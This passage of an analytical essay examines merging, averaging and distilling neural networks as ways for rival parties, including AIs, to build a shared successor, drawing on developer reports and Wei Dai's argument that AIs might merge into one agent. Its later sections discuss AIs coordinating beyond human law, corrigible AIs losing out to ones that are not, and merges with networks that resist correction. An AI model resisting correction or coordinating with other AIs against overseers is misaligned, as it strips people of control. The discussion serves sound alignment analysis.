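The parties could instead train a new network on a weighted sum of their rewards. Once they agree on how to scale their rewards, they can use the weights they negotiated, and they can inspect the sum before training starts. They still can't read what the network learns from it. To check that nobody tampered with the training, they would have to repeat or supervise the whole run.

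They could also keep both parents running and multiply their probabilities. Each party can then confirm that its own network is intact, and the rule for combining them is short enough to read. But this takes twice the computation for as long as the system runs. Whoever operates it could also change the weights later, so the parties have to keep trusting the operator. Dai hoped merging would remove this kind of permanent burden.

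Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate others, the teachers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the replies and learns from the probabilities the teachers assign to them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model built this way. Its developers trained separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, then trained one student to minimise its KL divergence from them.

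The product of two policies minimizes the weighted sum of these divergences. So if both parents score every reply, with weights w and 1 − w, a perfectly trained student computes their product in a single network. If the student learns each token separately, it computes the stepwise product instead, which has the same problem over long sequences. In theory, this makes distillation a very good way to build the compromise that a handshake requires.

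When developers distill several specialists into one model, they often use only one teacher per example. *Motif 3* (2026) describes doing this with seven specialists, sending each example to the specialist in its domain. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same arrangement with twelve teachers, including one for safety and one for human preference. Each teacher has 250 billion parameters, so the developers kept one in the accelerators' memory at a time and swapped in the others as needed. Using one teacher per example keeps the amount of computation from growing with the number of teachers.

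This is a sensible way to collect skills. But if the teachers had rival goals, the method would train the student to pursue one goal on some kinds of prompt and the other on the rest, making its goals incoherent.

| Method | What the parties can check | Cost | Fidelity to the agreed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the parameters | The calculation exactly, but the goal only by testing | Almost nothing to build, one network to run | Approximate for small updates, unreliable for large ones |
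| Train on the summed reward | The reward, but the learned goal only by testing | A full training run | Good if training succeeds |
| Distil both parents | How far the student is from each parent on sampled prompts | A training run that also uses both parents | Close to the product if both parents score every reply |
| Run both parents | Both parents and the rule that combines them | Two networks to run indefinitely | Exact for a single choice if the parents trained with the same penalty |

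Merging and distillation can also work together. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) started the student from a merge of six specialists, then distilled the specialists into it with equal weights. Averaging alone is least reliable when models have moved far from their shared starting model, as these specialists had. The student recovered 97.0% of the specialists' average gain, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. Starting from a merge requires a shared architecture, but ordinary distillation doesn't, so it could in principle work for less closely related parents.

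Averages can also preview the results of training with little compute. *MergeMix* (2026) merged experts from different domains in various proportions to find good proportions for a mixture of training data. Two parties could likewise use averages to explore possible weights, then train the actual successor on the summed reward.

### Would AIs merge more easily than humans?

Dai suggested in 2008 that AIs might find merging so attractive that any society of them would voluntarily become a single agent. Minds that couldn't merge might rewrite themselves to share a utility function and have a trusted third party check the result. Dai noted that this process might stall when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain.

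The economist Robin Hanson has argued that humans could live comfortably among far more capable robots, provided the robots used the same laws among themselves as they used with humans. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replies that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let humans correct it or shut it down. An AI that must guarantee its successors will be corrigible seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't guarantee this. If merging helps AIs compete, corrigible AIs will be at a disadvantage.

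*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* argues that AIs seem increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions, so the idea of merging those functions is no more helpful for them than it is for humans. Reading another AI's source code might be like studying a person's MRI scan. AIs could run copies of each other to see what they would do, but building a secure test environment should be hard for them for the same reasons it is hard for humans.

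Dai replies that self-improving AIs will probably end up with explicit values, because these are less vulnerable to drift and manipulation. Even without explicit values, AIs could negotiate and jointly build a successor. The nearest human equivalent is perhaps raising children together, which Dai expects to be much slower and less effective.

Merging networks that share a common ancestor takes very little computation, and humans can do nothing like it. But the comparison with an MRI scan seems right, since two parties can know every parameter of the merged network without knowing what goals it will pursue. Better methods for interpreting networks could change this. One commenter expects vastly superhuman AIs to be better at making themselves transparent, but advises against relying on AIs either to coordinate or to fail to coordinate.

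Dai's scheme also requires the successor's goal to stay fixed, because the parties check it only once. A network that keeps training after the merge can drift from the goal they verified. Averaging doesn't guarantee corrigibility either. Someone could average a corrigible network with one that resists correction, and the result could be hard to predict, since refusals survived some merges far better than others.

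### What developers merge, and what they test

Developers merge models for practical reasons, such as letting separate teams work in parallel. Cohere did this for Command A. It trained six expert models, one each for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual tasks, answering from retrieved documents, and long documents. It averaged their parameters, trained six more experts starting from the result, and averaged those.

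The developers chose the mixing weights by trial and error. Raising an expert's share usually improved the model in that expert's field, but the losses in other fields were much less predictable. When the developers left out one expert at a time, they found what they call collisions, in which one expert damaged the others' performance, sometimes because of small differences in style or formatting. Large changes in the weights moved the scores in a field by only 2–3%. That stability is useful for combining skills, but if goals behaved in the same way, adjusting the mixing weight λ would be an imprecise way to set a compromise between two agents' goals.

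Testing was the bottleneck, since merging takes little compute and Cohere used 500 separate measures. Cohere also found that merging good specialists didn't guarantee a model that people liked, so it added a final phase of training. In human comparisons with GPT-4o on coding, the model's win rate rose from 30.0% before this phase to 46.8% after it. Cohere tested the finished model for unsafe content and needless refusals, but the final phase had improved this behaviour more than any other phase, so we can learn little from those tests about how the merges alone affected it.

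Google trained Gemma 3 with improved versions of WARM, which averages reward models, and WARP, which averages policies (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). This WARP is unrelated to the method of the same name for estimating training data. Google tested the finished models on standard benchmarks and in blind comparisons by human raters. Its comparisons of design choices focus on architecture and vision, so they don't isolate the effect of averaging.

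Many merges involve no difference in goals. For OLMo 2, the research institute Ai2 averaged three or four checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from the middle stage of training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) compares such averages with single checkpoints on six data mixtures, and the average was always at least as good as the best single checkpoint. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints of one pretraining run. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that similar merges brought only small gains and came with trade-offs, so the developers kept an unmerged checkpoint.

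Occamy's two parent models were trained to behave in complementary ways. Averaging their parameters with equal weight produced a model that beat both parents on two agent benchmarks, scored between them on a third, and scored slightly below the better parent on a fourth. The developers therefore describe merging as a way to balance capabilities, not as a uniform improvement.

The closest case to an AI building its own successor comes from *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), in which AI systems train other models. In a run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the AI trainer averaged two models it had trained earlier, weighted 25% and 75%, and the result solved 12 of 50 command-line tasks. With weights of 30% and 70%, it solved only 5. Some of that difference may be luck, given so few tasks, but the trainer chose the first merge as the successor because it scored higher. That score measures competence and can't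 show whether a merge has also changed a goal.

### Merging again and again

If developers average two parents equally and then average the child equally with a third parent, the result is

½(½θ₁ + ½θ₂) + ½θ₃ = ¼θ₁ + ¼θ₂ + ½θ₃.

If parents are merged one at a time, with each new parent averaged equally with the previous result, the third parent contributes half of the final parameters just because it was added last. With ten parents, the last still contributes half and the first two contribute about 0.2% each. Any party that understood this would want to join last, so it might be hard to persuade anyone to go first.

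The parties can fix the shares by giving each newcomer a mixing weight of

λ = w_new / (W + w_new),

where w_new is the share it is owed, in any common unit, and W is the total owed to those who have already merged. With three equal parties, λ is ½ for the first merge and ⅓ for the second. Cohere's developers point out that a linear merge of linear merges is itself a single linear merge, so anyone can calculate the final shares from the sequence of weights.

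A parent's influence halves with each merge only if nobody trains the model between merges. Cohere's second group of experts all started from the first merged model. Averaging them keeps that model at full strength and adds only a fraction of each expert's new update. Early parents then have more influence than successive halving would give them, although later training can overwrite what they contributed. Starting each generation from the last merged model also gives the new parents a recent common ancestor, which keeps them easy to merge.

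Giving each parent model the correct share of the average doesn't guarantee it the correct influence on the merged model. As with averaged reward models, a parent with a 25% share can pass on only a sixteenth of the strength of a trait that it alone has, while a trait that all the parents have in the same form keeps its full strength. Repeated merging should therefore favour whatever a family of models has in common, including its faults, and gradually remove what only one party wanted.

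The shares follow from arithmetic, and Cohere's two rounds of merging show that skills can survive more than one merge. The prediction about goals is inferred from single merges and toy networks. Testing it would require tracking known goals through several generations.

Developers who merge repeatedly should test each child on the skills its parents share and on choices where the parents' goals conflict, using varied wording and more than two options. They should also test it in the fields where each parent trained, because general questions can miss a narrow harm. They should repeat these tests after any further training.

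The parties need to compare each new child with the original parents as well as its immediate parents, because small losses add up over generations. If every generation keeps 90% of a trait's strength, each comparison with the immediate parents shows a modest drop, but after ten generations only about 35% is left. Deleting the original parents, so that neither party keeps a rival copy, would rule out testing them later, so the parties should first record their choices on a large set of test cases.
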